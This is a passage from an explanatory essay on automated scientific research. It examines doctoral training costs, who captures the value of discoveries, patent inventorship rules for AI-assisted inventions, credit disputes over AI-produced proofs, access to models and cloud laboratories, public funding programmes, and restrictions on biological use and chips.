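These proposals are sensible, but they don't cover who would pay. Laboratories trained students partly through work they needed done anyway. At the prices Anthropic's team assumed, AI could do 500 hours of a student's data cleaning for about $3,000. If the student does it by hand to learn, the laboratory waits longer for work it could have bought cheaply. Students, and supervisors under pressure to publish, will be tempted to use AI instead. Castellacci and colleagues argue that without guidance, copying the AI's output is the rational choice for a doctoral student short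 of resources. Redesigned training therefore needs funders to pay for it, or universities to require it. Gross and colleagues found few universities with AI policies that explicitly address dissertation research.

Training also affects how many AI experts a field has. Agrawal and colleagues point out that students who use AI for writing and coding get better at using it, but may not develop the critical thinking that makes it most useful. In their model an expert needs both skills, so a course that teaches only prompting does not produce any more experts.

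### Hiring and enrolment

Hiring committees that count papers will favour young scientists who use AI to write more of them, and others may feel they have to do the same. *The Human Guarantee* warns of such an arms race. Castellacci and colleagues cite a simulation by Jiang (2025) in which AI causes a surge in submissions to journals. Early adopters gain, but the surge lowers acceptance rates for everyone, and junior faculty at less prestigious institutions suffer disproportionately. A simulation can't show that this is already happening. Committees could reduce the pressure by judging only a few works from each candidate and asking the candidate to explain them, much as STOC now asks authors to do. This takes more time than counting papers, but candidates would find it much harder to fake understanding than to raise their paper count with AI.

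AI could also affect how many people start a doctorate, but in Japan enrolment was falling before ChatGPT came out. The number of new doctoral students there, not counting working adults and students from abroad, fell from about 12,000 in 2003 to about 5,000 in 2022, according to the Japanese series on biologists' careers. The Japan Science and Technology Agency attributes the decline to uncertainty about how to live during the degree and worry about finding a job afterwards. AI may now add to the worry about jobs.

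A fall in computer science enrolment would be just as hard to interpret. Enrolment could fall because students fear that AI will take programming jobs, or because the supply of graduates has caught up with demand. In the US, visa rules or the cost of studying could keep foreign students away. Most computer science students never become researchers, so even a decline caused by AI would be weak evidence of a change in the supply of scientists. Applications to doctoral programmes, broken down by subject and nationality, would be better evidence. If fear of AI is the main reason for a decline, domestic applications should fall most in subjects like mathematics and theoretical computer science, and least in those that need laboratory work.

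## Who owns the results and earns from them

Scientists, their employers and their suppliers usually receive only a small part of what a discovery is worth. Most of the rest goes to users, who get a better or cheaper product. Appropriability is the share of the value that the discoverer or owner can keep. Automation could change that share, and it adds the company that supplies the AI as another claimant.

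Suppose a new catalyst will save factories $100 million over its life, and the firm that discovers it charges them $6 million in licence fees. The firm pays $1 million to an AI company, $2 million to a cloud laboratory and $1 million to its scientists, and keeps $2 million. The factories and their customers keep the other $94 million. If AI replaced the scientists and the AI company doubled its price, $1 million would move from the scientists to the AI company, and the other shares would stay the same. If a rival found an equally good catalyst and competition cut the fees to $4 million, the firm's profit would disappear and the factories and their customers would gain $2 million.

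### The 2% that innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the US between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and that share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. A simple formula gives the same result:

share kept over an innovation's life = initial share × r ÷ (r + e)

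Here e is the rate at which the innovator's share erodes, and r is the rate at which people discount future benefits. With r at 9%, the innovator keeps 7% × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or 2.2%.

| Assumption | Share kept |
|---|---|
| 7% at first, eroding by 20% a year | 2.2% |
| Rivals catch up twice as fast | 1.3% |
| Rivals catch up half as fast | 3.3% |
| The innovator captures 14% at first | 4.3% |

Automation could raise or lower the innovator's share of the value. An AI system that reads a patent and proposes other molecules for the same job would help rivals catch up, but a firm could slow rivals down by keeping its best models and data private. Users would still get most of the value unless the change was much larger than any in the table.

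Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and owners of some discoveries keep more. But the share can be small even for patented drugs. *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* (Philipson and Jena, 2006) estimates that the companies that developed HIV drugs captured about 5% of the drugs' value.

### How an AI company can earn from research

Most AI companies sell access to their tools through subscriptions or fees that rise with use. A scientist who makes a billion-dollar discovery with a tool pays the same as one who used it just as much and found nothing. The AI company is paid immediately, whether or not the research succeeds.

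Some AI companies also want a share of what their customers discover. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, predicts in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and intellectual property agreements "will share in the value created". *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints* reports her example of a customer that licenses OpenAI's technology, finds a successful drug and pays OpenAI a portion of the drug's sales.

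Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of any discovery made with ChatGPT. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said Friar meant deals with large organisations that had expressed interest, not claims on individual scientists.

A royalty on a future drug is worth much less than the eventual payments suggest, because the drug may fail and any payments are years away. Suppose an AI company helps start a drug project in return for 2% of sales. By Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates, the project has an 8.5% chance of approval and takes almost ten years. If the drug then sells $500 million a year for ten years, the company receives $10 million a year. After allowing for the risk of failure and an 11% annual cost of capital, the royalty is worth about $1.8 million on the day the project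 starts. A company with hundreds of such deals could spread the risk, but it would still have to pay for its chips a decade before most of the royalties arrived.

Some drug companies have already agreed to share revenue from new drugs with the AI companies that help discover them. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, which has the same parent company as Google DeepMind, announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drug companies agreed to pay Isomorphic a combined $82.5 million upfront, up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects reach certain milestones, and royalties on sales of any resulting drugs.

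The remaining option is for an AI company to keep its discoveries. Insilico Medicine did this with rentosertib, the lung drug now in a Phase 3 trial. If the drug succeeds, Insilico won't have to share the proceeds with a customer, but it has to find the money for the trials. A company that sells AI to drug firms while developing its own drugs may also worry its customers, who would give a competitor a good idea of what they are working on.

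DeepMind has moved from giving results away to restricting them. It released AlphaFold2's code and predictions free, including for commercial use. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson and colleagues described in *Nature* in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. At first outsiders could use it only through a website that limited daily use and barred commercial work. DeepMind released the code that November, but gave the trained model only to academics who applied for it. In February 2026 its sister company Isomorphic announced a more accurate drug-design system and kept it for its own projects and partners.

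The restrictions came as the models got closer to doing work that drug companies would pay for. Knowing a protein's shape helps with thousands of questions, but few of them lead directly to a sale. Predicting which molecule will bind to the protein replaces part of a drug company's own work. The developer's advantage can shrink quickly, though. By November 2024, a team at MIT had released Boltz-1, which was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and which companies could use freely.

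### Why a machine can't be an inventor

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application, in exchange for publishing how it works. The application must name the inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this rule around the world by naming an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container, among other things. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, held that only humans can be inventors.

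The court left open how much a person must contribute when AI helps. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the ordinary test, under which the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. That person must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", complete enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, that may generate ideas but can't be an inventor.

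Earlier guidance, from February 2024, used a test for joint inventors to judge whether a person working with an AI system had contributed enough to count as an inventor. The Patent Office withdrew it because a machine can't be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) describe the change as one of emphasis. They say both versions rely on the same court decisions, but examiners should now be more willing to grant patents. The guidance instructs examiners and doesn't bind judges.

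*AI Is Inventing Molecules*, by the American law firm Sterne Kessler, objects that the guidance merges the question of who conceived an invention with the question of who may legally be named as its inventor. If an AI system supplied the whole idea, calling it a tool doesn't make its user the person who had the idea.

European law also requires a human inventor, but seems to require a smaller contribution from that person. In the European Patent Office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), an appeal board rejected an application that named Thaler as inventor while stating that DABUS had conceived the invention. The board still concluded that inventions developed with AI can be patentable. It reasoned that using an AI system takes some human input, so it should in principle be possible to find a person whose contribution helped to cause the invention. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent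 Office* notes that the board didn't define how large that contribution must be.

The board cited two national courts that had gone further. Germany's highest civil court held in 2024 that a person qualifies as an inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if AI did most of the work. A Swiss court accepted Thaler as the inventor in 2025 because he had helped provide data and train DABUS, and had recognised that its output was an invention.

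In China, an inventor must have made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. Rules in force since January 2026 specify that the inventor must be a natural person and forbid applicants to list an AI system, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) explains that this is because only a person who can hold rights under civil law can hold an inventor's rights.

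### A compound from an autonomous laboratory

Suppose a chemist asks a self-driving laboratory for a molecule that kills a drug-resistant bacterium. A model generates 30 million structures and narrows them to 22. Robots make and test these, and one, compound X, works. The numbers come from a real project, described by Sterne Kessler, that found the antibiotic DN1. In that project, people made and tested the compounds.

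When a chemist wants to patent a molecule found through an AI search, the American test is whether a person had a definite idea of that molecule. Before the search, the chemist had only a goal. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) explains that a prompt shows what problem someone wanted to solve, not that they had solved it. A more specific prompt helps the chemist's case. Yam News (2026) reports that the law firm Nixon Peabody contrasts a request to find every possible therapy in a body of cancer data with one that supplies particular patients' genetic data and asks for genes that meet set conditions.

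After the search, the chemist knows what X is only because the machine found it. American courts have held that confirming the activity of a molecule someone else conceived doesn't make a person an inventor, but identifying the active structure may count if nobody had conceived the molecule before. Because the law doesn't recognise a machine as an inventor, a chemist who picked X out of the 22 could argue that nobody had conceived it before, though that argument is much weaker if robots also picked X.

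The likely outcomes depend on what the chemist contributed:

| Chemist's contribution | American test | German test |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and read the result | Probably fails | May pass |
| Tested the 22 molecules and identified X | Uncertain | Probably passes |
| Chose X and can explain why its structure works | Better chance | Probably passes |
| Had the idea of altering X to make compound Y | Passes for Y | Passes for Y |

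The chemist would probably get a patent even in the weakest case. The American office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones, the European office doesn't check, and Chinese examiners generally check only if they have evidence of a problem. The risk is that a competitor later challenges the patent in court.

In April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that Fortress Iron's patents on cable railings were invalid because the company couldn't correct the list of inventors. Fortress Iron had left off two people who worked for an outside contractor. It later admitted that both were co-inventors, but could find only one of them. Crowell's *Who Invented That?* points out that if AI alone conceived an invention, there is no lawful inventor to add. Nixon Peabody warns that one claim to such an invention might invalidate a whole patent, including the parts that people invented.

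According to IPWatchdog, a challenge is hard to win when records are poor, because the challenger must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. But a self-driving laboratory records nearly everything it does. A challenger could use its logs to show exactly when the software chose X and that no person had mentioned the structure before then, so the chemist may be easier to challenge than someone who took no notes.

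Patent law therefore gives customers a reason to understate what AI contributed, while an AI company that wants a royalty has a reason to emphasize it. They can avoid this dispute by tying payment to the product's sales, regardless of who invented it.

The law firm Sterne Kessler expects companies that doubt their patents will hold to keep discoveries secret instead. Secrecy works better for a manufacturing process than for a medicine, because regulators need to know a medicine's structure and competitors can analyse it. Sterne Kessler proposes changing American law so that the owner of an invention could apply for a patent without naming an inventor.

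Allowing patents on AI-made inventions would make them safer to invest in, but it would also grant 20-year monopolies on ideas that might cost a few hundred dollars to generate. Economists usually justify patents as a way to recover the cost of innovation. That argument holds for drugs even when discovery is cheap, because somebody still has to pay for the trials. It is much weaker for a catalyst that a self-driving laboratory finds in a week and a factory can use the following month.

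### Who gets the credit

Nobody can patent a theorem, so mathematicians earn from their discoveries mainly through credit, which leads to jobs, grants and prizes. In 2026 AI companies began competing with them for that credit.

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, after about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026). OpenAI denies seeing it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says prompts from the preceding two months couldn't have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which covers the harder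 case, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

Outsiders can't settle this from the published proofs. Even if no prompt reached the model, hearing that an approach looked promising could have helped OpenAI decide where to use its computing power. Such a hint is more valuable than it used to be, because a company with thousands of agents can follow it up in days. Scientists may become more reluctant to discuss unfinished work, or to type it into a tool whose owner could publish first.

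The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, concerned published work. In October OpenAI released a proof that a version of the theory is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). This omission is easier to fix because OpenAI can add the missing credit without anyone having to establish who heard what.

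The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* anticipated such problems in June 2026. A working group of 16 academics wrote it, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It argues that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they draw on, so authors who use these models should search for the sources themselves and say so when they can't trace them. It also argues that credit and responsibility should stay with people.

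Better citations would solve only part of the problem. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that mathematicians cite the results they use directly but not the results behind those. If a person's theorem supports an AI proof and 50 later AI proofs build on that proof, the person may get one citation instead of 50. This already happens to human authors, but it would happen faster if machines wrote most of the proofs in between.

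AI companies disagree on whom to list as the author. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem names only "OpenAI". According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the whole company had contributed, and that it would be unfair to name only the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

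Anthropic's practice conflicts with the declaration and with most publishers' rule against listing AI tools as authors, which exists because the tools can't take responsibility for the work. OpenAI at least names someone who can correct a mistake, as the company did when it withdrew three of its October manuscripts. But its practice makes individual employees' contributions hard to see, which could matter to a young mathematician who later applies for a university post.

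Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* calls the declaration's insistence on human authors a political position that doesn't follow from the definition of an author. That seems right, because someone could consistently say that Claude found a proof and still refuse to list Claude as an author. Authorship partly serves to decide who gets rewarded and who answers for errors.

### Whether automated research will concentrate wealth

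If a few companies own the machines that make discoveries, they might end up with most of the income from those discoveries. This assumes that automated research depends on inputs that few companies have, that the owners can keep much of what the machines discover, and that competition doesn't take away their profits.

The case for scarce inputs rests mainly on computing power, which Friar calls the scarcest resource in AI. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualized revenue grew at nearly the same rate, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. This shows that chips limited one company's sales, but Friar has an interest in persuading investors that more chips will bring more revenue.

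Research also needs scarce inputs other than computing power. In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory that has automated half its tasks spends only 9% of its budget on machines. If the other tasks are physical experiments and clinical trials, most of the money will go to technicians, hospitals and laboratory owners, who are far more numerous than AI companies. Computing power matters much more in mathematics and software, where it may be the main thing a researcher has to buy.

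The premise that ownership will be strong is the easiest to challenge. Innovators have historically kept about 2% of the value they created, an open rival to AlphaFold 3 appeared within months, and American patents on AI-made inventions are legally uncertain. Companies can respond with secrecy. For example, a firm that uses its best model only in its own laboratories doesn't have to show competitors how the model works.

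A small share can still make a few people very rich. If automated research created an extra $1 trillion of value a year, and innovators kept 2.2% of it, as Nordhaus estimated, they would earn $22 billion. His estimate doesn't cover how many innovators would share that money, so it could go to three firms or to thousands.

The profit from selling AI to laboratories depends on competition. If only one company sold AI to the laboratory in Jones's model and raised its price tenfold, the laboratory would still progress 2.3 times as fast as without AI. It would therefore keep buying, and AI's share of its budget would rise from 9% to 24%. If the old price had just covered the AI company's costs, nine tenths of its revenue would be profit. A competitor selling at the old price would eliminate that profit.

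Several companies now sell capable models, and others offer models that anyone can download. The Navier–Stokes dispute suggests that no company had the problem to itself. But competition between AI suppliers doesn't guarantee competition in what they discover, because a patent goes to whoever files first. If two companies pursue the same 100 drug targets and one is reliably a week faster, it could get all 100 patents, though in practice luck and different choices of molecule would divide them more evenly. The slower company could also often patent another drug for the same disease.

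Wealth is most likely to concentrate where research needs little besides computing, owners can keep the results secret or patent them securely, and one company has a lasting lead. Software comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Drug discovery has stronger patents, but trials give hospitals and established drug companies a claim on the income. Patients could still receive most of the value, although many would have to wait until the patent expired and the price fell.

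## Who can use automated research and who chooses its questions

Even if most of the value of automated research goes to patients and factories, a few organisations could still control what it studies. People who say that automation will open up science, or close it off, may mean any of these:

- **Access to results** is being able to read a discovery and build on it.
- **Access to tools** is being able to use the models and laboratories on one's own problems.
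- **Power over the agenda** is being able to decide which problems get money and machine time.

Access to research results can spread while control over the tools and the questions becomes more concentrated. Anyone could read the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, but nobody outside the company could use the model that wrote them, and OpenAI chose the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. A cloud laboratory can have the opposite effect. It lets outsiders use expensive equipment, but a company that rents the equipment can keep its results secret.

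### How automation could widen access

Cloud laboratories let scientists run experiments without buying robots. Boston University has had a cloud laboratory, the DAMP Lab, since 2018, and outside researchers can commission biological studies there without visiting (Boston University, 2026). The university wants ordering an experiment to be as easy as using a chatbot. A researcher would ask what happens if a particular gene is added to a bacterium, software would design a test that meets safety guidelines, and the researcher would approve it with a click. Douglas Densmore, who founded the laboratory, hopes this will reduce the capital needed to start a biotechnology company. Renting helps occasional users most, because they wouldn't use a robot enough to justify its price.

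Some self-driving laboratories are cheap enough to own. The Chicago machine that grows silver films cost less than $100,000. Boston University is getting $20 million to expand its cloud laboratory, enough to buy the equipment for about 200 such machines. But the Chicago machine does only one kind of experiment, and its owner needs someone who can build and repair it.

*Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) considers both central facilities and networks of separate laboratories as ways to widen access. Small laboratories can pool their work. Axios' *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* describes five laboratories around the world that combined AI-guided experiments and found 21 candidate materials for organic lasers. The two approaches differ in who chooses the research questions. The owner of a small machine decides what to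 study with it, while the user of a central facility can run only the experiments it offers and has to wait for a turn.

Access to language models has spread further than access to robots, because anyone can download a capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days downloadable models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

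In September, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated that open models lag behind closed ones by about four months. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lag lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. On the same trend, a 93-day lag would let them handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla finds that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

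A three-month lag matters little to a scientist working on a three-year project, but much more in a race to patent a molecule or prove a theorem. With a downloadable model, a researcher can also keep the exact version used in a study and rerun the analysis years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. However, none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so scientists can't easily check whether that data included the answers to the questions they test a model on.

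### How automation could narrow access

The 93-day lag that Raschka reports covers only released models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a scientist with the best downloadable model is about six months behind the company's own researchers. In that time, the company may solve the problems that outsiders wanted to work on, as OpenAI's mathematics release illustrates.

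Downloading a model is free, but running a large one takes a lot of computing power. AI companies give some of this away. Google's *Gemini for Science* offers 10,000 scientists free use of the highest tier of Antigravity, its platform for AI agents, but that is only about 0.3% of the number who have used AlphaFold's structures. Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) describes a programme that gives credits to researchers working on "high-impact projects". Such programmes widen access to tools, but they also give the company some power over the research agenda because it decides which projects qualify.

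Governments could pay for the computing instead. In *The American Science Acceleration Project*, Hourihan (2025) asks Congress, on behalf of leading research universities, to spend $440 million a year on the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data. The universities would benefit, but so would scientists whose projects don't interest any AI company. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has also announced regional hubs to expand access to computing for researchers, students and teachers.

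Scientists' use of AI is concentrated in certain countries. Codreanu and colleagues found that use of Google's AI rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce. They used data from Google's ATLAS project, which mapped AI use across 150 countries and 140 languages (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026).

Much of the concentration may reflect where scientists live. A country with 100 times as many scientists as another would use 100 times as much AI even if scientists in both countries used it equally on average. Use per scientist would therefore better measure whether AI is widening the gap between countries. Google's data also exclude people who use other companies' models, including the Chinese ones that anyone can download.

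The large gains that Kusumegi and colleagues found among scientists in Asia suggest that language models may narrow the gap between countries, but these were gains in writing papers, which takes little equipment. Laboratories are harder to spread to more countries. Sujai Shivakumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that few countries are capable in all three of AI, robotics and advanced computing.

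### Who pays for the public programmes

The largest public effort is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, with the aim of doubling American scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves every 13 years. If that trend would otherwise continue, doubling productivity in ten years would make it 3.4 times as high as on the old trend. This comparison works only if the government measures productivity as Bloom and colleagues do. If it counted papers instead, the target would be much easier to reach.

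In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects from a $293 million funding round. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists who leads them and who takes part:

| | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
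| Other | 0 | 14 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7% of the projects. One reason so many take part is that large teams had to include a private partner, as Wilkinson (2026) explains in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Small teams didn't have to, so a question that interests no company could still get a small grant, but not a large one.

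Companies also supply many of the tools. Eleven of them have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. That is about eight times the size of the July funding round. But credits are worth less to a scientist than cash, because they can be spent only on what the donor offers. They also cost the donor less than their face value if the donor normally profits from the same services.

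Teams that win awards can use the Genesis Mission platform, which combines companies' models with the Department of Energy's supercomputers. The July announcement sets no general rule on who keeps the data. By October the department had selected 297 projects, including 12 larger ones that will share $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These figures don't show how many laboratories are operating, and the department can still cancel a selection while it negotiates terms.

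The NSF's programme is more directly about access to laboratories. NSF is giving 20 teams $380 million over four years to run a network of cloud laboratories that researchers can program remotely. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding at least $20 million. The programme has grown from the four to six laboratories and $100 million originally planned in NSF's *Test Bed* (2025).

Only organisations that already had suitable facilities could apply for the funding, and they can't spend it on buildings. This should get the network running sooner, but it also sends the money to places that already had equipment. The laboratories must recruit outside users, including people from small colleges, and companies can use them too. First-time users need some laboratory experience.

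Astera will help the teams publish data openly and quickly, and the laboratories have to develop shared data standards. Standards make results easier to combine, but they don't by themselves require companies to publish them. The programme would give outsiders access to results as well as tools only if companies using the programme share their data.

Canada and the UK have smaller programmes. Axios reported in 2024 that Canada was investing $200 million, its largest research grant ever, in self-driving laboratories led by the University of Toronto. The British government funds the Materials Innovation Factory, a partnership between the University of Liverpool and Unilever, which makes soap and food. Despite the public funding, Unilever has a reason to keep a promising formula to itself. Who keeps the data probably depends on each project's contract.

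### How the choice of questions could shift

Automation lowers the cost of answering some questions much more than others. Suppose a funder can study either catalysts or seabird migration, at $100,000 a question. Automation then cuts the cost of a catalyst question to $10,000, while a migration question still costs $100,000. If the answers are equally valuable, the funder should move money to catalysts, where $100,000 now pays for ten answers instead of one.

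But the hundredth catalyst result may be worth much less than the first good study of the birds. A funder that considers the value of each extra answer will therefore stop moving money at some point, while one that counts papers will keep going because every paper counts the same.

A laboratory has to keep paying for the tasks it can't automate, because it needs them to finish the project. Whole subjects don't have this protection. A funder can stop supporting seabird research, for example, without harming projects on catalysts.

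Questions with plenty of data have a similar advantage, because a specialised model needs something to train on. The advantage can grow, as better models attract more scientists, who produce more data. Funders can break this cycle. One of the Genesis Mission's October projects, for example, will make a database of RNA structures five times as large so that models can learn from it. Other projects cover fusion, geothermal energy, rare-earth metals, microchips and particle physics. These are natural choices for an energy department but would be an odd set of priorities for science as a whole.

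The Genesis Mission may also affect research outside the Department of Energy. The NSF has encouraged applicants to its existing programmes to align their proposals with the mission's goals. An ecologist who adds an AI component to win a grant may do better research or spend time and money on something the project didn't need.

How much funding other subjects lose depends on whether the money for AI is new. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's senior science adviser expects overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. If spending on AI rises while the total falls, spending on all other research combined must fall. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. Comparing each field's budget before and after the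 mission began would be more informative than either the reports or his denial.

AI could also influence the research agenda by suggesting what to study. *GIScholarBench* (2026) compared research directions proposed by language models with the topics of papers that scientists went on to write in geographic information science, which uses computers to analyse maps and locations. The scientists' papers covered a broader range of topics. On a scale where 1 would mean covering the field's whole range, they averaged about 0.22, compared with 0.12 for Claude's suggestions and about 0.09 for Gemini's and ChatGPT's.

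The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many scientists with different interests wrote the real papers. One scientist's suggestions might be as narrow as a model's. But if thousands of scientists ask the same few models what to work on, the models' narrowness matters more than any one person's.

Scientists seem to be exploring more, by at least one measure. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that they increasingly worked in more than one field after 2022. The gap in exploration between scientists whose papers show many signs of AI writing and those whose papers show few also widened. This doesn't prove that AI caused the change, since the heavy users were already more inclined to explore. Younger scientists tended to use AI more in their writing, but established ones may have been better able to move into new areas. That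 would make sense if the power to choose research questions depends on job security and funding as well as on tools.

The evidence on exploration is compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers cover a slightly narrower range of topics. If a thousand chemists all start publishing on the same biological problem, each has explored a new field, but science as a whole has become narrower.

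### Neglected diseases

Diseases that mainly affect poor people are a good test of whether cheaper research changes which diseases get studied. Companies neglect these diseases because patients can't pay much, so cheaper drug searches, like the robot scientist Eve's search for malaria drugs, could help.

If AI made the early work before human trials free, the average cost of an approved drug would fall from $454 million to $315 million, by Sertkaya and colleagues' figures. The effect on a company's decision depends on what it expects to earn from the drug, after the costs of making and selling it:

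| Expected earnings | Profit now | Profit if early work is free |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $146 million | $285 million |
| $400 million | −$54 million | $85 million |
| $50 million | −$404 million | −$265 million |

If early research were free, the drug in the middle row would be worth developing, but the one in the bottom row, whose patients are probably the poorest, still would not be. The calculation ignores the cost of capital, and trials for some diseases may be much cheaper than average, but a company still needs to recover the cost of its trials.

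A charity or government doesn't need to make a profit, so cheaper research would help it more than it would help a company. With $1 billion, it could pay for about 2.2 approved drugs at today's average cost, or about 3.2 if early research were free. Automation could therefore lead to more treatments for neglected diseases even if it didn't change companies' priorities, provided someone else paid for the trials.

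Free results haven't been enough to redirect drug research. AlphaFold's predictions cover proteins from parasites as well as people, yet Hill and Stein found no clear increase in drug testing. Access to laboratories could help more, because a malaria researcher could order the tests instead of waiting for a company to run them. But the NSF designed its network mainly for researchers in the US, and malaria is most common in countries with few laboratories of this kind.

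### Restrictions on biological use

Some limits on access are deliberate. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes two versions of the same model. Fable is available to the public but has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos.

The argument for limiting who can use automated research is that knowledge useful for designing a vaccine can also help someone make a disease more dangerous. A single misuse could do more harm than delaying many projects. The argument against limits is that they favour large institutions, which have lawyers and safety officers to handle applications for access. An independent researcher or a small university abroad may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

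The case for screening applicants depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose 10,000 laboratories apply and ten intend to cause harm. Screening stops nine of the ten but also turns away 2,000 honest applicants. If each dangerous applicant had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, stopping nine of them prevents an expected $900 million of harm. Screening is worthwhile if turning away an honest laboratory costs society less than $450,000 on average. Halving the number of honest applicants turned away would double that threshold, so a faster and fairer application process would strengthen the case for screening.

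Downloadable models also weaken the restrictions. If they matched the best closed models in biology within three months, limits on the closed ones would mostly just delay access to those capabilities. Raschka's figure is based on general scores, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. A three-month delay could still be valuable if governments and laboratories used it to prepare.

Laboratories can check for misuse later in the process, since a dangerous design does no physical harm until someone makes it. The NSF requires its cloud laboratories to prevent inappropriate use and to develop ways of monitoring users. Such checks could allow more open access to models, with closer control over experiments. But monitoring also lets the operator see other people's unfinished research, which some scientists will dislike for the same reason they hesitate to type an unpublished idea into a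 chatbot.

### Restrictions on chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier rules restricted exports of the chips, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries.

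Supporters of the rule can argue that an export ban has little effect if the buyer can use the same chip over the internet, and that the chips could help China's armed forces as well as its scientists. Critics can reply that the rule also slows harmless research and gives China another reason to develop its own chips.

It could also affect scientists with no connection to China. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Kimi was the best downloadable model when Raschka made his comparison, only two weeks after the rule took effect. If Chinese releases slowed so much that scientists had to rely on Ergo's developers instead, and those developers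 stayed as far behind as they were in December, the lag would grow from 93 days to 177.

American companies could prevent this by releasing better models for download, but those models would then be available in China too, which would partly defeat the rule's purpose. A government that wants to widen scientists' access to AI while denying it to a rival has to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.
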